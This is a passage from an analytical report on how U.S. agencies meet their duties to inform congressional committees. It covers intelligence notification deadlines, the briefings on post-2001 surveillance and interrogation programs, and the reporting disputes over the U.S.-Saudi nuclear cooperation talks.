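Each agency head must also appoint a senior official with access to all relevant information, put the internal process in writing and train staff every year. The access requirement addresses a problem Representative Mike Conaway raised in 2009. Agencies had made their legislative affairs offices responsible for notices, but staff there did not attend every sensitive meeting, so they could not report matters they had not heard about.

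Congress has also written some specific items into law alongside the standing duty. The U.S. Code's *Notification of memoranda of understanding*, for example, requires each agency to give the committees a copy of any agreement with another part of the government about significant operational activities or policy. Such agreements are useful triggers because they are written and have at least two parties, although the word "significant" again leaves the agency some discretion.

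### When the 14 days begin

The directive gives an agency 14 days to notify the committees, counted from the agency head's "final determination" that a significant activity should be reported, not from the event itself. Suppose an engineer discovers on January 10 that a collection system has been gathering the wrong people's messages. Lawyers study the problem for months, and on June 1 the agency head decides that the committees should be told. A letter sent on June 15 meets the deadline, even though 156 days have passed since the discovery. If she never makes a final determination, the 14-day period never begins.

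Under such a clock, perhaps none of the 79 days between the discovery that uranium was missing at Argonne in 1949 and the notice to Senator McMahon would have counted. The directive tells agencies to set up processes for identifying reportable matters in good time, but it sets no limit in days for that stage, where long delays are most likely. Notices also need not give the date of the determination, so the committees may be unable to tell whether an agency met even the 14-day limit.

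One reason for the design is that an agency often does not know at first whether it has a serious failure or a faulty sensor, so a deadline that ran from the first suspicion would produce many mistaken notices. The directive already partly addresses this problem by letting an agency give preliminary notice orally and send the full account later. A deadline that ran from discovery could work the same way.

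The deadline for legal interpretations is stronger. An agency's general counsel must notify the committees within 30 days after the agency begins an activity that relies on a significant new reading of the Constitution or federal law. Investigators can establish afterwards when an activity began, so a general counsel cannot gain time by putting off her decision. She still decides whether the interpretation is significant, and an agency that had adopted a bold legal theory would have some motive to call it ordinary.

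ODNI must also send the committees an annual report on violations of law by intelligence personnel. The report must include violations that an agency's inspector general has substantiated, even if the agency head disagrees. For this item, someone other than the official responsible for the program can trigger the report.

Criminal cases can cause further delay. Before an agency gives the committees information that bears on a criminal investigation, it must consult the Justice Department, and the attorney general and the director of national intelligence settle any disagreement. The directive sets no time limit for this process.

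### Whether officials follow a list

Supporters of lists expect them to prompt people who would otherwise not think of Congress. The Guatemala case is the best evidence for this. The Intelligence Oversight Board found that officers knew about the allegations against their informants but no system required them to pass these on, while the agency's administrators knew the rules on leases and guard posts. But after Guatemala the CIA introduced the regulation and the accountable officers, its director made notification a priority, and the agency disciplined some employees. Because these changes came together, a later improvement would not show which had worked. The board wrote only that the new system "should" improve performance.

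The 2009 review provides a little direct evidence that a second look at the same facts can change a decision not to brief. According to Litt, some agencies went back through their records, found "a couple of matters" they had decided not to brief, and concluded that they probably should have. However, the agencies were reviewing themselves, and Litt said they had found nothing systemic.

The number of notices is weak evidence of their quality. Conaway cited 800 briefings and 500 written notifications, but said he was not persuaded that volume meant quality. Litt thought that no process would work unless people throughout an agency asked themselves whether Congress needed to know what they were doing. A list can encourage that habit, because a junior officer can point to an item on it when her supervisor would rather not report the matter.

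The House committee's investigation shows how little a list can do when officials are unwilling to report. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Chairman Reyes Statement on Completion of Committee Investigation* (2010) reports that the committee examined sixteen cases across three administrations in which Congress had not received complete, timely and accurate information. Silvestre Reyes, the chairman, said that in several of them "certain individuals did not adhere to the high standards" that the agencies had set for themselves. The committee also looked at the CIA's part in the shooting down of a missionary plane over Peru, which happened five years after the agency issued its regulation. The agency's inspector general had found that officers deliberately misled Congress about the shooting, so the problem was not a lack of guidance.

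### Whether a list becomes a ceiling

Critics fear that officials will treat a list as the limit of what they must report. Representative Anna Eshoo complained at the October 27 hearing that the duty to inform had turned into "multiple choice", with officials accepting an obligation to report one thing but not another. Representative Rush Holt thought the agencies had also narrowed the duty by speaking only of "notification", when the statute requires them to keep the committees "informed". Litt replied that agencies had to provide whatever the committees needed for oversight, but that a letter might be enough for a routine matter, such as the opening of a new facility.

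The CIA's 1996 regulation contains the clearest sign of a ceiling. After dealing with significant activities, failures and illegal acts, it turned to the rest of the standing duty. It promised to keep the committees informed of all major policies and activities, but then sorted the specific circumstances that required a report into three categories:

- activities in which a committee had expressed a continuing interest;
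- developments in matters the CIA had already reported; and
- activities that the CIA expected to appear in the media.

All three categories covered subjects that the committees already knew something about or would soon read about in a newspaper. An important program that was secret, unlisted and unknown to the committees fit none of them. In a notice titled *Reviewing and Reporting Significant DI Activities to Agency Management and Congress*, the CIA reminded its analysts that the duty to inform continued whether or not an activity fell into a listed category, then gave the same three examples.

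Critics most often cite the program that Panetta disclosed in 2009. Eshoo said she could not see how eight years of silence were possible when the CIA's own regulation was "absolutely clear". Some officials had argued that there was no duty to report because the program had never become "operational", a word that does not appear in the statute. Litt defended part of this reasoning, arguing that an activity is "anticipated" only when there is some commitment to carry it out. But he agreed that significant spending would create a duty to report before any final decision to go ahead, and that other concrete steps might too.

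In an earlier session, published as the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Legal Perspectives on Congressional Notification* (2009), former CIA inspector general Britt Snider also said that ideas still "percolating" inside an agency need not be reported. He and Litt were right that some threshold is necessary, but a program that has lasted eight years has probably passed any sensible one. The officials' argument rested on their reading of a word in the statute, not on a gap in a list. The episode shows that officials will use a narrow definition when they have one, but it does not show that the list limited what they had to report.

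Nobody at the open session on October 27 described an official withholding something because it was missing from a list. The evidence that lists prompt officials to report is therefore somewhat better than the evidence that lists limit what they report. But cases of the second kind are harder to find, because no letter is sent and the committee may never discover what it missed. Directive 112 tries to prevent such cases by stating that its criteria are not exhaustive, though, as with any standing duty, an official can ignore that statement at little risk.

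A better-chosen item might reduce the problem. Frederick Schwarz, chief counsel to the Senate's investigation of intelligence abuses in the 1970s, suggested at the same hearing as Snider that Congress should look at how the executive branch handles a matter internally. If it tries to confine a decision to a tiny group, he said, the matter is almost by definition significant. Directive 112 has no such item, but one could be written precisely, for example by requiring notice of any program to which fewer than fifty people have access. Managers could then avoid the trigger only by giving more people access, which would make concealment harder.

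### Germany's open wording

German law uses a standing duty that includes a significance test. Bavaria's *Art. 4 Pflicht der Staatsregierung zur Unterrichtung* requires the interior ministry to inform a parliamentary oversight panel comprehensively about the general activity of the state's domestic intelligence office and about "matters of special importance". The state government must report on other matters if the panel asks. The article does not define special importance, so the ministry has to decide which matters qualify.

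The federal law on the Parliamentary Oversight Panel, which supervises the national intelligence services, had the same gap until 2016. In 2015, the public learned that the foreign intelligence service had been searching communications for terms supplied by the NSA, some of them aimed at European targets. Parliament then amended the law to include three examples of what has special importance: substantial changes in the security situation, internal matters that considerably affect an agency's ability to do its job, and incidents that are the subject of political debate or public reporting. The words "in particular" introduce the examples, so the list is open, like the one in Directive 112.

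Because these examples are in a statute, the agencies cannot quietly drop one the way ODNI dropped the item on media exposure in 2011. The second example is the most useful, since it could cover a serious internal failure that nobody outside the agency has noticed. But it applies only if the effect on the agency's work is considerable, so it may not cover an illegal surveillance program that works very well. The third example would cover such a program, but only after a journalist or politician had found out about it.

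## Surveillance, detention and CIA programs after 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the George W. Bush administration ran several intelligence programs that it wanted very few legislators to know about. The standing duty applied to all of them. The table shows how long three of the programs ran before the full committees heard of them.

| Program | Start | Committee leaders first told | Full committees told | What led to the wider notice |
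|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance without warrants | October 2001 | October 2001 | May 2006 | Press reports, then a nomination that needed the Senate's consent |
| CIA interrogation with coercive techniques | August 2002 | September 2002 | September 2006 | Bush's decision to acknowledge the program publicly |
| CIA program that Leon Panetta disclosed | 2001 | June 2009 | June 2009 | A new director learned of it |

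### Briefings on warrantless surveillance

On October 4, 2001, Bush authorized the NSA to intercept international communications without warrants when it suspected a link to terrorism, and to collect phone and internet records in bulk. According to a review by the NSA Office of the Inspector General, his order deferred any notice outside the executive branch, although he said he intended to tell Congress when national defense allowed. A week later Nancy Pelosi, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wrote to the NSA asking for briefings on its surveillance. Michael Hayden, the agency's director, was also pressing the White House for permission to inform Congress. He briefed the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee on October 25.

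The NSA could clear NSA, CIA and FBI staff to work on the program, but Hayden needed White House approval for each member of Congress. By June 2002 more than 500 people knew about the program. By January 2007 the total was 3,033, including 60 from Congress, according to a working draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General. The two intelligence committees together had fewer than forty members, so telling all of them in 2002 would have added little to the risk of a leak.

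Officials released a list of the briefings in May 2006. *Congress told 30 times about NSA programs* (2006) reports that the list showed 30 sessions and 31 members. Half of the sessions took place in the previous five months, after *The New York Times* revealed the program. Legislators therefore received about fifteen briefings in the first four years, mostly in groups of two to four.

Members who attended could not discuss the program with colleagues, including others on their own committees. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's vice chairman, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter after a briefing on July 17, 2003. He wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff or counsel, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the program (Media Matters, 2006). Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, later said he had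 heard no objection from Rockefeller in nearly three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying*. Rockefeller replied he had made his concerns known from the start.

Hayden defended the briefings, saying that they lasted as long as members wished and that nobody at any of them told the NSA to stop. The Southeast Missourian's *Hayden says Congress informed of surveillance program* reports that in 2009 he recalled wanting members to know that the program was "bigger than a bread box". He may well have spoken frankly, but few legislators would demand an end to a counterterrorism program after one oral briefing and no legal advice, so their failure to object is weak evidence that they understood or approved of it.

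The administration nevertheless treated the briefings as congressional support for the program. In March 2004 Justice Department lawyers concluded that part of the program, the bulk collection of internet records, lacked a legal basis, and the acting attorney general refused to approve its renewal. On March 10 White House officials met with the congressional leaders without inviting anyone from the Justice Department. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, recorded a consensus in favor of continuing, but Pelosi, Rockefeller and Senator Tom Daschle later denied there was one. The next day Hayden continued the program without the attorney general's signature, citing the members' support, the program's value and the advice of the NSA's own lawyers. Bush withdrew the authority for the disputed collection on March 19, after senior Justice Department and FBI officials nearly resigned.

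Secrecy also disrupted reporting inside the executive branch. In February 2003 the NSA's inspector general discovered that the agency had not told its overseers about some violations of Bush's order, because none of the overseers had clearance to read about the program. Until then, the NSA's quarterly reports had stated that its director knew of no unlawful surveillance beyond what the reports described.

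For five months after the press revealed the program, the administration resisted briefing the full committees. In March 2006 it briefed a seven-member Senate subcommittee. Then Bush nominated Hayden to run the CIA, and Roberts insisted that every member needed to know about the program before the confirmation hearing, according to his press release, *Senator Roberts Convinces White House to Allow Full Intelligence Committee*. Officials briefed both full committees on May 17, the day before the hearing. Senators had similarly used John McCone's nomination to the Atomic Energy Commission in 1958. Senator Evan Bayh, who attended his first briefing that day in May, could not say how complete it was, remarking that "you never know what you don't know."

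### The legal argument over limited notice

In January 2006 Cumming examined whether the law had allowed the administration to tell only the Gang of Eight about the NSA program. The law allowed such limited notice only for covert action, and the program, as officials had publicly described it, seemed to be intelligence collection. Cumming therefore concluded that limited notice "would appear to be inconsistent with the law", which required the administration to inform the intelligence committees of every other intelligence activity.

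Cumming considered several replies the executive branch might make. It could invoke the "due regard" exception for sources and methods, but Congress had accepted that exception only for sensitive details of a program and had not recognized a right to conceal that the program existed. The executive could also argue that the statute did not stop the committees' leaders from telling their colleagues. Both committees' rules gave every member access to papers the committee received, but such a right is of little use if officials brief the leaders orally and leave no papers.

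The following month, in *Responses to Questions from Senator Feinstein*, Moschella (2006) replied for the Justice Department to a question about whether it had kept any other programs secret from committee members. He named none. He relied on the "due regard" clause, which he read as allowing more limited disclosure of exceptionally sensitive matters. He added that administrations of both parties had long briefed only the committees' leaders on such matters, and quoted Cumming as acknowledging that those leaders had accepted the practice. Cumming had written this, but in a passage about what the executive branch "could point out" in its defense.

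Cumming's reading fits the statute better. If "due regard" let officials limit notice of any sensitive program to a few leaders, Congress would have had no reason to write a separate rule for covert action, with its own conditions. The history of limited briefings is a stronger argument for limiting notice, because the committees' leaders could have refused to attend them. But the other members also had a right to the information, and they could not have waived that right for a program they did not know existed. No court ruled on the question.

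### What the CIA told Congress about interrogation

The CIA detained suspected terrorists under a covert action authorization that President Bush signed on September 17, 2001. It allowed the agency to capture and hold people but did not mention interrogation. Because the program was a covert action, the president could lawfully limit notice to the Gang of Eight. However, the CIA at first disclosed its interrogation techniques only to the four leaders of the intelligence committees, a smaller group that the statute does not recognize.

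The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the program using more than six million pages of CIA records and published a summary of its report in December 2014. It found that the CIA first described its coercive techniques to the committee's leaders in September 2002, after interrogators had waterboarded the prisoner Abu Zubaydah. Bob Graham, the chairman at the time, asked for more information. The CIA did not provide it, and its officers noted in internal messages that he would leave the committee in January.

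The participants later disagreed about what officials had told them. Pelosi said officials had told her waterboarding was legal but not that they were using it, while Porter Goss, the House committee's chairman, said members had understood what the CIA was doing. In 2009 the CIA gave Graham four dates on which it said it had briefed him. He checked his notebooks, and the agency conceded that three were wrong. A written notice would have settled most of these disputes.

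The other members of the Senate committee learned about the techniques on September 6, 2006, the day Bush acknowledged the program in a speech. Before that day, the CIA had refused to answer their questions about interrogation. By then, 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody.

The briefings for the full committee were also inaccurate. Hayden, by then the CIA's director, testified in April 2007 that interrogators had never punched or kicked detainees. According to the agency's records, officers had punched a prisoner, Gul Rahman, who later died in custody. The CIA also told Congress it had held fewer than 100 people. In January 2009 an officer told Hayden that the true figure was higher, and wrote afterwards that Hayden had instructed him to keep it at 98.

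As with the NSA program, officials cited the briefings as proof of support. After several senators wrote to Hayden to object, he told a group of foreign ambassadors that every committee member was "fully briefed" and called the effort "America's program".

The CIA wrote its response in 2013 and released it alongside the Senate report. It acknowledged mistakes and conceded that it should have prepared Hayden better to testify about events before his time as director. But it denied that officials had systematically misled Congress or impeded its oversight, and it attributed the limits on briefings to the White House. The CIA and Republican senators also objected that the committee's staff had not interviewed the officers involved. The lack of interviews weakens the report's conclusions about intent more than its findings of inaccuracy, which rest on comparing what officials told Congress with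 the agency's own records.

Under an event-triggered rule requiring notice within 48 hours of approving a new interrogation technique, legislators would have been informed in August 2002, about a month earlier than they were. The rule would not have made later briefings accurate, and the committee could check those only once it had the CIA's internal records. The committee's investigation resulted from the news in December 2007 that the agency had destroyed videotapes of interrogations.

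Briefing more members did affect legislation. In February 2008, less than eighteen months after the full committee's first briefing, Congress passed a bill that would have limited the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual. President Bush vetoed it. Four leaders who could not discuss the techniques with anyone could hardly have built a majority for such a bill.

### The program Panetta disclosed

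On June 23, 2009, CIA officers told Leon Panetta, who had become director in February, about a counterterrorism program that the agency had begun in 2001. Panetta cancelled it and informed both intelligence committees the next day. According to press reports, the program was a plan to send small teams to capture or kill al-Qaeda's leaders, and Cheney had instructed the CIA not to tell Congress. The program had gone unreported for almost eight years, under three previous directors.

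Officials who argued that the program had never become operational could point out that the CIA had started and stopped it several times without moving beyond planning and some training. On this view, it was not yet a "significant anticipated" activity. Officials could also treat it as carrying out the authorization Bush had signed in September 2001, much as the CIA had treated the mining of Nicaragua's harbors as part of an existing finding.

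The argument about maturity deals only with anticipated activities. The CIA had already spent money and held training, and these were past or current activities whether or not a mission ever followed. Officials planning killings in other countries could also easily have foreseen the consequences for foreign policy.

The disclosure quickly led to a partisan dispute. Pelosi, by then speaker of the House, had said in May that the CIA misled her about waterboarding, and Panetta had replied that misleading Congress was not the agency's policy or practice. Seven Democrats on the House committee now wrote that, by Panetta's account, officials had concealed significant actions since 2001. Republicans thought the Democrats were trying to protect Pelosi by exaggerating the importance of an undeveloped program.

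The House committee opened an inquiry in July 2009 and identified sixteen failures across three administrations, so it is hard to blame one president or party. But the committee examined known or suspected failures, so its inquiry cannot show how often agencies complied.

The wording of the duty did not change in any relevant way between 2001 and 2009. The committees most likely learned of the program because Panetta had played no part in the earlier silence and had little to lose by ending it. He also depended on CIA officers to tell him about the program, which they did only after he had been director for four months.

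### Phone records and the rest of Congress

The NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under President Bush's 2001 order. After the press revealed part of the surveillance program in 2005, one phone company told the government it would prefer a court order to a voluntary arrangement. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews surveillance requests in secret, issued an order on May 24, 2006, and the collection continued, now under court rules for using the records.

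The NSA sent both intelligence committees written notices after it broke those rules. The agency had been comparing new phone records with a list of numbers, most of which had never met the court's standard of suspicion. The government reported this to the court in January 2009. On April 10 the NSA sent the Senate committee a memorandum describing its progress and disclosing another problem it had recently found. In May it sent the House committee a similar memorandum, promising "the earliest possible notification of potential issues". ODNI later released both memoranda.

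These notices were much fuller than the early briefings on warrantless surveillance, probably in part because the court already knew about the main violation and the NSA would have gained little by hiding it from the committees. However, the violation had continued for more than two years before anyone reported it to the court, and no duty to inform could have revealed it before the government recognized it.

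Most other legislators knew far less, although they had to vote on the law behind the program. Before votes to extend that law in 2010 and 2011, the executive branch prepared a short classified paper on the bulk collection for all members of Congress to read. Both committees invited their colleagues to read the 2010 version. In 2011 the House committee did not forward the invitation, though it held classified briefings. Many representatives first elected in November 2010 may therefore have voted without knowing that the paper existed.

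Members who did know faced other obstacles. According to WVTF's *What Did Congress Really Know About NSA Tracking* (2013), members who wanted to review classified reports first had to know what to ask for. They then read the reports in a secure room without their phones, and could take notes but not keep them. Representative Keith Ellison complained that the material was dense and full of jargon, and that he could not discuss it with his staff. Senator Susan Collins had received a monthly threat briefing as a senior member of another committee, but it did not cover this program.

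Members of the intelligence committees could not easily warn their colleagues. In 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall said that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the law, but secrecy rules prevented them from explaining what they meant.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders to the press. Two years later Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The intelligence committees had known about the collection for years and had supported renewing it. Public anger surely influenced the vote as much as the information did, but the history suggests that an agency can fully meet a standing duty to inform two committees while most legislators do not know what they are voting for.

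### The 2010 amendments

Congress revised the rules on limited notice in the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010, which President Barack Obama signed that October. House Democrats had wanted the committees, not the president, to decide when fewer members should hear about a covert action. The White House threatened a veto, and Congress settled for four milder requirements:

- When the president limits notice of a covert action to the Gang of Eight, he must give those members his reasons in writing.
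- He must tell every member of the intelligence committees that he has given a limited notice, and provide a general description of its subject that is consistent with his reasons for secrecy.
- Within 180 days he must either give all the members access or submit new written reasons for continuing to withhold it. Each new statement starts another 180 days.
- The head of each intelligence agency must certify every year that, to the best of his or her knowledge, the agency has met its duties to inform the committees. An agency head who cannot do so must explain why and describe what is missing.

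The act also made clear that the information agencies owe the committees includes the legal basis for an activity.

Had these rules applied to the interrogation program when the Senate committee's leaders heard about the techniques on September 27, 2002, the other members would have learned that a notice existed and roughly what it concerned. The president would have had to renew his reasons for secrecy seven times before September 2006. He could have done so, since nobody outside the executive branch has to approve the reasons, but the other members could have asked questions, and each renewal would have required someone in the White House to consider whether the secrecy was still justified.

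The rules on limited notice apply only to covert action, so they would not have covered warrantless surveillance. An administration that accepts Moschella's reading of "due regard" can still brief only a few leaders on a collection program, and it need not give written reasons, tell the other members or review the decision after 180 days. Congress added these safeguards for covert action, where the law already permitted limited notice, but not for collection programs, where Cumming thought officials had used limited notice without authority.

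The yearly certification covers collection programs. It also addresses a weakness of the standing duty, that an official can stay silent. A director who signs a false certificate has made a statement that investigators can later check against the facts, and in Lupia and McCubbins's terms he risks a penalty for lying. But the words "to the best of his or her knowledge" protect a director whose staff have not told him something. Panetta could have honestly certified full compliance in March 2009, three months before he learned of the program he disclosed.

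Little is publicly known about the amendments' effects. The statements of reasons, general descriptions and certifications go to the committees in secret, so outsiders cannot count how often presidents have limited notice since 2010 or tell whether any agency head has refused to certify. Directive 112 followed a year later, so the effects of the two would be hard to separate even with better records. The clearest gain is that committee members now have a right to know when there is a covert action notice they have not received, so they can at least ask to see it.

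## Nuclear talks with Saudi Arabia and the 2020 audit

Outsiders can rarely check whether officials have met a standing duty, because the evidence usually stays in secret files. Talks on nuclear exports to Saudi Arabia are an exception. In March 2019, Senators Robert Menendez, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, to review how the executive branch was handling the talks. After a year's work, the auditors could not determine whether the executive branch had kept Congress informed.

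### The duty in section 123(e)

Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, American companies cannot export major reactor parts or certain nuclear materials to another country until the two governments have signed a cooperation agreement. The State Department negotiates these "123 agreements" with the Energy Department's technical help and consent. Each agreement must normally meet nine conditions meant to keep the partner from using the exports for weapons.

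Since 2008, section 123(e) has required the president to keep the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Foreign Relations committees "fully and currently informed of any initiative or negotiations" for a new or amended agreement. Congress used the same phrase in 1946, but here it covers a single subject rather than everything an agency does. Former congressional staff who helped draft the provision told GAO they wanted to prepare the committees to consider any agreement that resulted. Early information matters because Congress has limited power over a finished agreement. The agreement takes effect after 90 days of congressional session unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it, and the president can veto that resolution.

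Legislators of both parties wanted Saudi Arabia to accept two terms that the nine conditions do not include. The first was to give up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, because both processes can produce material for a bomb. The second was to adopt the Additional Protocol, which gives International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors more information and access to more places. Saudi Arabia had resisted both terms, and its crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible.

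### An audit with little cooperation

From May 2019, the auditors asked the State Department, the Energy Department and the National Security Council for basic facts, such as when discussions with Saudi officials took place and who attended. The Energy Department provided information on its export authorizations, and both departments described their general procedures. The National Security Council provided no substantive information. In January 2020, after reading a draft of the audit, the State Department produced a list of its congressional briefings since 2013, but its officials would not discuss what they had said at those briefings.

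The auditors therefore narrowed their aims and relied on documents, officials from other agencies and more than 30 interviews with former officials, congressional staff, industry representatives and outside experts. Eight interviewees were current or former staff of the two committees, from both parties.

GAO's *U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation* (2020) identified formal negotiations in 2012 and March 2018. It also found eight other contacts in which the two governments discussed nuclear cooperation and five in which they may have done so. These contacts included ministers' meetings, a phone call, a trade mission and a letter, but the auditors could not confirm that they had found every contact. The table lists these contacts alongside the briefings and gives the number of Energy Department authorizations for companies to share nuclear technology with Saudi Arabia.

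| Period | Formal negotiations | Contacts that covered nuclear cooperation | Contacts that may have | Authorizations signed | Known briefings to the two committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 2012 | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 2017 | None | 1 | 3 | 1 | One, in December |
| January–March 2018 | March 2018 | 1 | 1 | 1 | One, in January, to the House committee |
| April 2018–June 2019 | None | 3 | 0 | 5 | None |
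| July–December 2019 | None | 2 | 1 | 0 | Two on nuclear cooperation generally, which may have covered Saudi Arabia |

The committees thus apparently received no briefing for more than a year after the March 2018 negotiations. The State Department did brief the House Oversight Committee on the Saudi talks in May 2019. That committee, which section 123(e) does not mention, was investigating private efforts to promote nuclear exports to Saudi Arabia.

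Senators did learn some details of the talks at hearings. In May 2018 the secretary of state told the Foreign Relations Committee that he had asked Saudi Arabia for an agreement that would not permit enrichment. But the American position may have softened later. In September 2019 the energy secretary wrote to his Saudi counterpart that the kingdom would have to give up enrichment and reprocessing for the term of the agreement, whereas officials had publicly supported a permanent restriction. A committee preparing to judge an agreement would want to know about this difference. Bugos (2020) notes in *GAO Seeks Light on Nuclear Cooperation Talks* that Bloomberg reported parts of the letter at the time.

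GAO could not determine whether the agencies had kept the committees fully and currently informed, and it did not find that the president had broken the law. The limited information the agencies supplied did not support the State Department's claim of consistent reporting. Lupia and McCubbins had recommended this kind of verifier, but an auditor does little to increase the chance of exposure if the agencies can decline to answer. The subject was also much less secret than a covert action.

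### When a conversation becomes a negotiation

The Atomic Energy Act does not define "negotiations", and officials gave Congress opposite reasons for saying little. According to one committee staff member, officials said they had no duty to keep the committee informed because the United States was not in negotiations with Saudi Arabia. In September 2019, an assistant secretary of state told a hearing that he could not go into details because negotiations were under way.

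The first reason depended on a narrow definition of negotiation. State and Energy Department officials told the auditors that the State Department always led negotiations, so a conversation without it did not count as one. Under this definition, the energy secretary could discuss the terms of an agreement with the Saudi energy minister any number of times without anyone having to tell the committees. But some officials described the less formal contacts since 2012 as negotiations too.

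The narrow reading also left out the word "initiative". Congress had asked to hear about "any initiative or negotiations", and a cabinet secretary's letter setting out the required terms of an agreement is surely at least an initiative.

The second reason was more sensible, since a government may weaken its position by publicly revealing what it would accept. But officials could have addressed that concern by briefing the committees in private, and section 123(e) specifically required them to report ongoing negotiations.

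A standing duty that covers all of an agency's activities leaves officials little room to argue about whether it applies. Section 123(e) covers only one kind of activity, so officials first had to decide whether that activity had started. The word "negotiations" worked like the trigger in an event-triggered notice, and officials could read it as narrowly as others had read "hostilities". But Section 123(e) set no deadline, and committees had no document to look for that would mark the start of the Saudi talks, because the State Department, which normally authorizes negotiations in a memorandum, relies on a blanket one from the 1970s for nuclear cooperation.

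### How staff found out

Several committee staff members told GAO that they had learned of developments from the press or the nuclear industry, although they had asked the executive branch to keep them informed. One learned of the March 2018 negotiations from an article a few days before they began. Another said that since late 2017 the agencies had provided information only in response to forceful measures, such as holds, which senators use to delay votes on nominees. As with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's use of a nomination in 1958, holds worked only when senators already suspected that they were missing something.

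Many of the staff members remembered agencies briefing the committees regularly in earlier years, sometimes without being asked. One former staff member disagreed, saying agencies had also told Congress too little about the Saudi talks in those years. This is only one person's recollection, but it deserves some weight because the auditors' chronology lists no briefing on Saudi Arabia before December 2017. If that person was right, the first Trump administration was following an established habit, and a change of president alone would not have fixed it.

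The committees missed news of the talks, but this probably did little damage at the time. The 2018 negotiations changed nothing in the draft agreement, and by early 2020 the two governments had still not resolved the disagreements left over from 2012.

### Scheduled briefings as a remedy

GAO suggested that Congress add scheduled briefings to the standing duty by amending the Atomic Energy Act. The amendment would require briefings at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and specify what they should cover, for example difficulties in getting partner countries to accept nonproliferation conditions. GAO also recommended that the State Department commit to regular, substantive briefings without waiting for a new law.

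A fixed briefing schedule avoids disputes over whether negotiations exist. If a briefing is due on April 1, officials have to attend and report, even if only to say that nothing has happened. Required content matters too, because officials could otherwise meet the schedule by speaking only in generalities. But a schedule does not guarantee timely news, since officials can wait almost three months to mention something that happened the day after a quarterly briefing.

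The State Department accepted the recommendation but argued that its briefings in 2018 and 2019 already met it. In July 2021, its officials told the auditors that they now contacted committee staff every quarter to arrange briefings. GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented. The briefings took place "roughly every several months", depending on when staff were free, and officials described them as more substantive than before. The evidence for this improvement comes mostly from the department itself, and a later administration could drop the practice because it is voluntary.

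Congress does not appear to have amended the Act as GAO asked. GAO's follow-up records no amendment, and a summary of the law in the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026) includes no requirement for scheduled briefings.

### Reports on technology transfers

The energy secretary can authorize companies to share some nuclear technology abroad before any 123 agreement exists, under rules called Part 810. Between December 2017 and February 2019 he signed seven authorizations for Saudi Arabia, which let companies discuss and market civilian nuclear projects there. He signed the first on December 13, 2017, the same day the State Department briefed staff of both committees.

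Lawmakers then spent several months trying to find out what the authorizations contained, according to *KSA and Part 810* (Hibbs, 2019). They seemed to have ample legal grounds to ask. Section 303 of the Act gave the energy secretary a separate standing duty to keep Congress informed of his activities, and it required any agency to supply nuclear information that the responsible committees requested.

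Hibbs suggests that officials may have read "committees of jurisdiction" narrowly, since staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that deals with nuclear weapons and their spread, might assume that they answered only to the Armed Services committees. Congressional sources also complained that the executive branch had withheld information on other subjects, such as arms sales, by calling it proprietary. The Atomic Energy Act protects companies' trade secrets, but Hibbs argues that the department could still have shown the authorizations to lawmakers in confidence. He thinks the department acted within its powers in granting them and doubts that they hid anything scandalous, in which case its reluctance created suspicion for little benefit.

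Congress had also required a report on technology-transfer authorizations at least every 90 days. This rule was in force during the Saudi dispute, so either the reports did not cover the Saudi authorizations or they lacked the details that lawmakers wanted. In 2021 Congress made the report yearly and tied it to the president's budget request, according to amendment notes published by CustomsMobile, a legal reference site. Committees may now wait about a year to learn of an authorization signed just after a budget request, by which time the company could have transferred the technology. A yearly report is easier to write and perhaps more likely to be read, but Congress made this change only a year after its own auditors recommended more frequent briefings on nuclear cooperation.

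### From the 2025 declaration to a finished agreement

In November 2025 the second Trump administration and Saudi Arabia declared their negotiations complete. Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said an agreement had to rule out enrichment and reprocessing. Jeanne Shaheen, its senior Democrat, wanted the same ban and the Additional Protocol. The administration had dropped both requirements. Either it had not told the two senators where the talks were heading, or it had told them and gone ahead despite their objections.

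An event-triggered report made the change public. The defense act for fiscal year 2020 bars the president from sending Congress the assessment that must accompany a 123 agreement unless the partner has an Additional Protocol in force. He can waive this rule by explaining his reasons to the relevant committees at least 90 days beforehand. He did so around November 24, 2025, a week after announcing the declaration.

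The Arms Control Association, which opposes the Saudi agreement, obtained the report. Its *Is Trump Jeopardizing Nonproliferation Efforts to Get A Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026) explains that, in the report, a special safeguards agreement between the two countries replaced the Additional Protocol. The report also listed enrichment as a possible area of cooperation but did not state what limits would apply. Still, the committees had written evidence of the main concessions nine months before they received the agreement. In March 2026 seven U.S. senators introduced the *No Nuclear Weapons for Saudi Arabia Act of 2026* (2026), which would prevent any Saudi agreement from taking effect without Congress's approval.

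In May 2026 the State Department still said it could not discuss the details, because the draft was under final review before signing, according to The Star's *US nuclear power pact with Saudi Arabia lacks strict guardrails, letter says* (2026). Officials had now said at different times that there were no negotiations to discuss, that negotiations were continuing and that the draft was under review, which gave them a reason to withhold details at every stage before signing.

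The two energy ministers signed the agreement in July, and President Trump sent it to Congress on August 24. This submission is the other reporting duty in section 123. Unlike the duty in section 123(e), it is self-enforcing, because the agreement cannot take effect until the two committees have had it for 30 days of session and the whole Congress for another 60. The waiting periods in the earlier atomic energy laws worked the same way.

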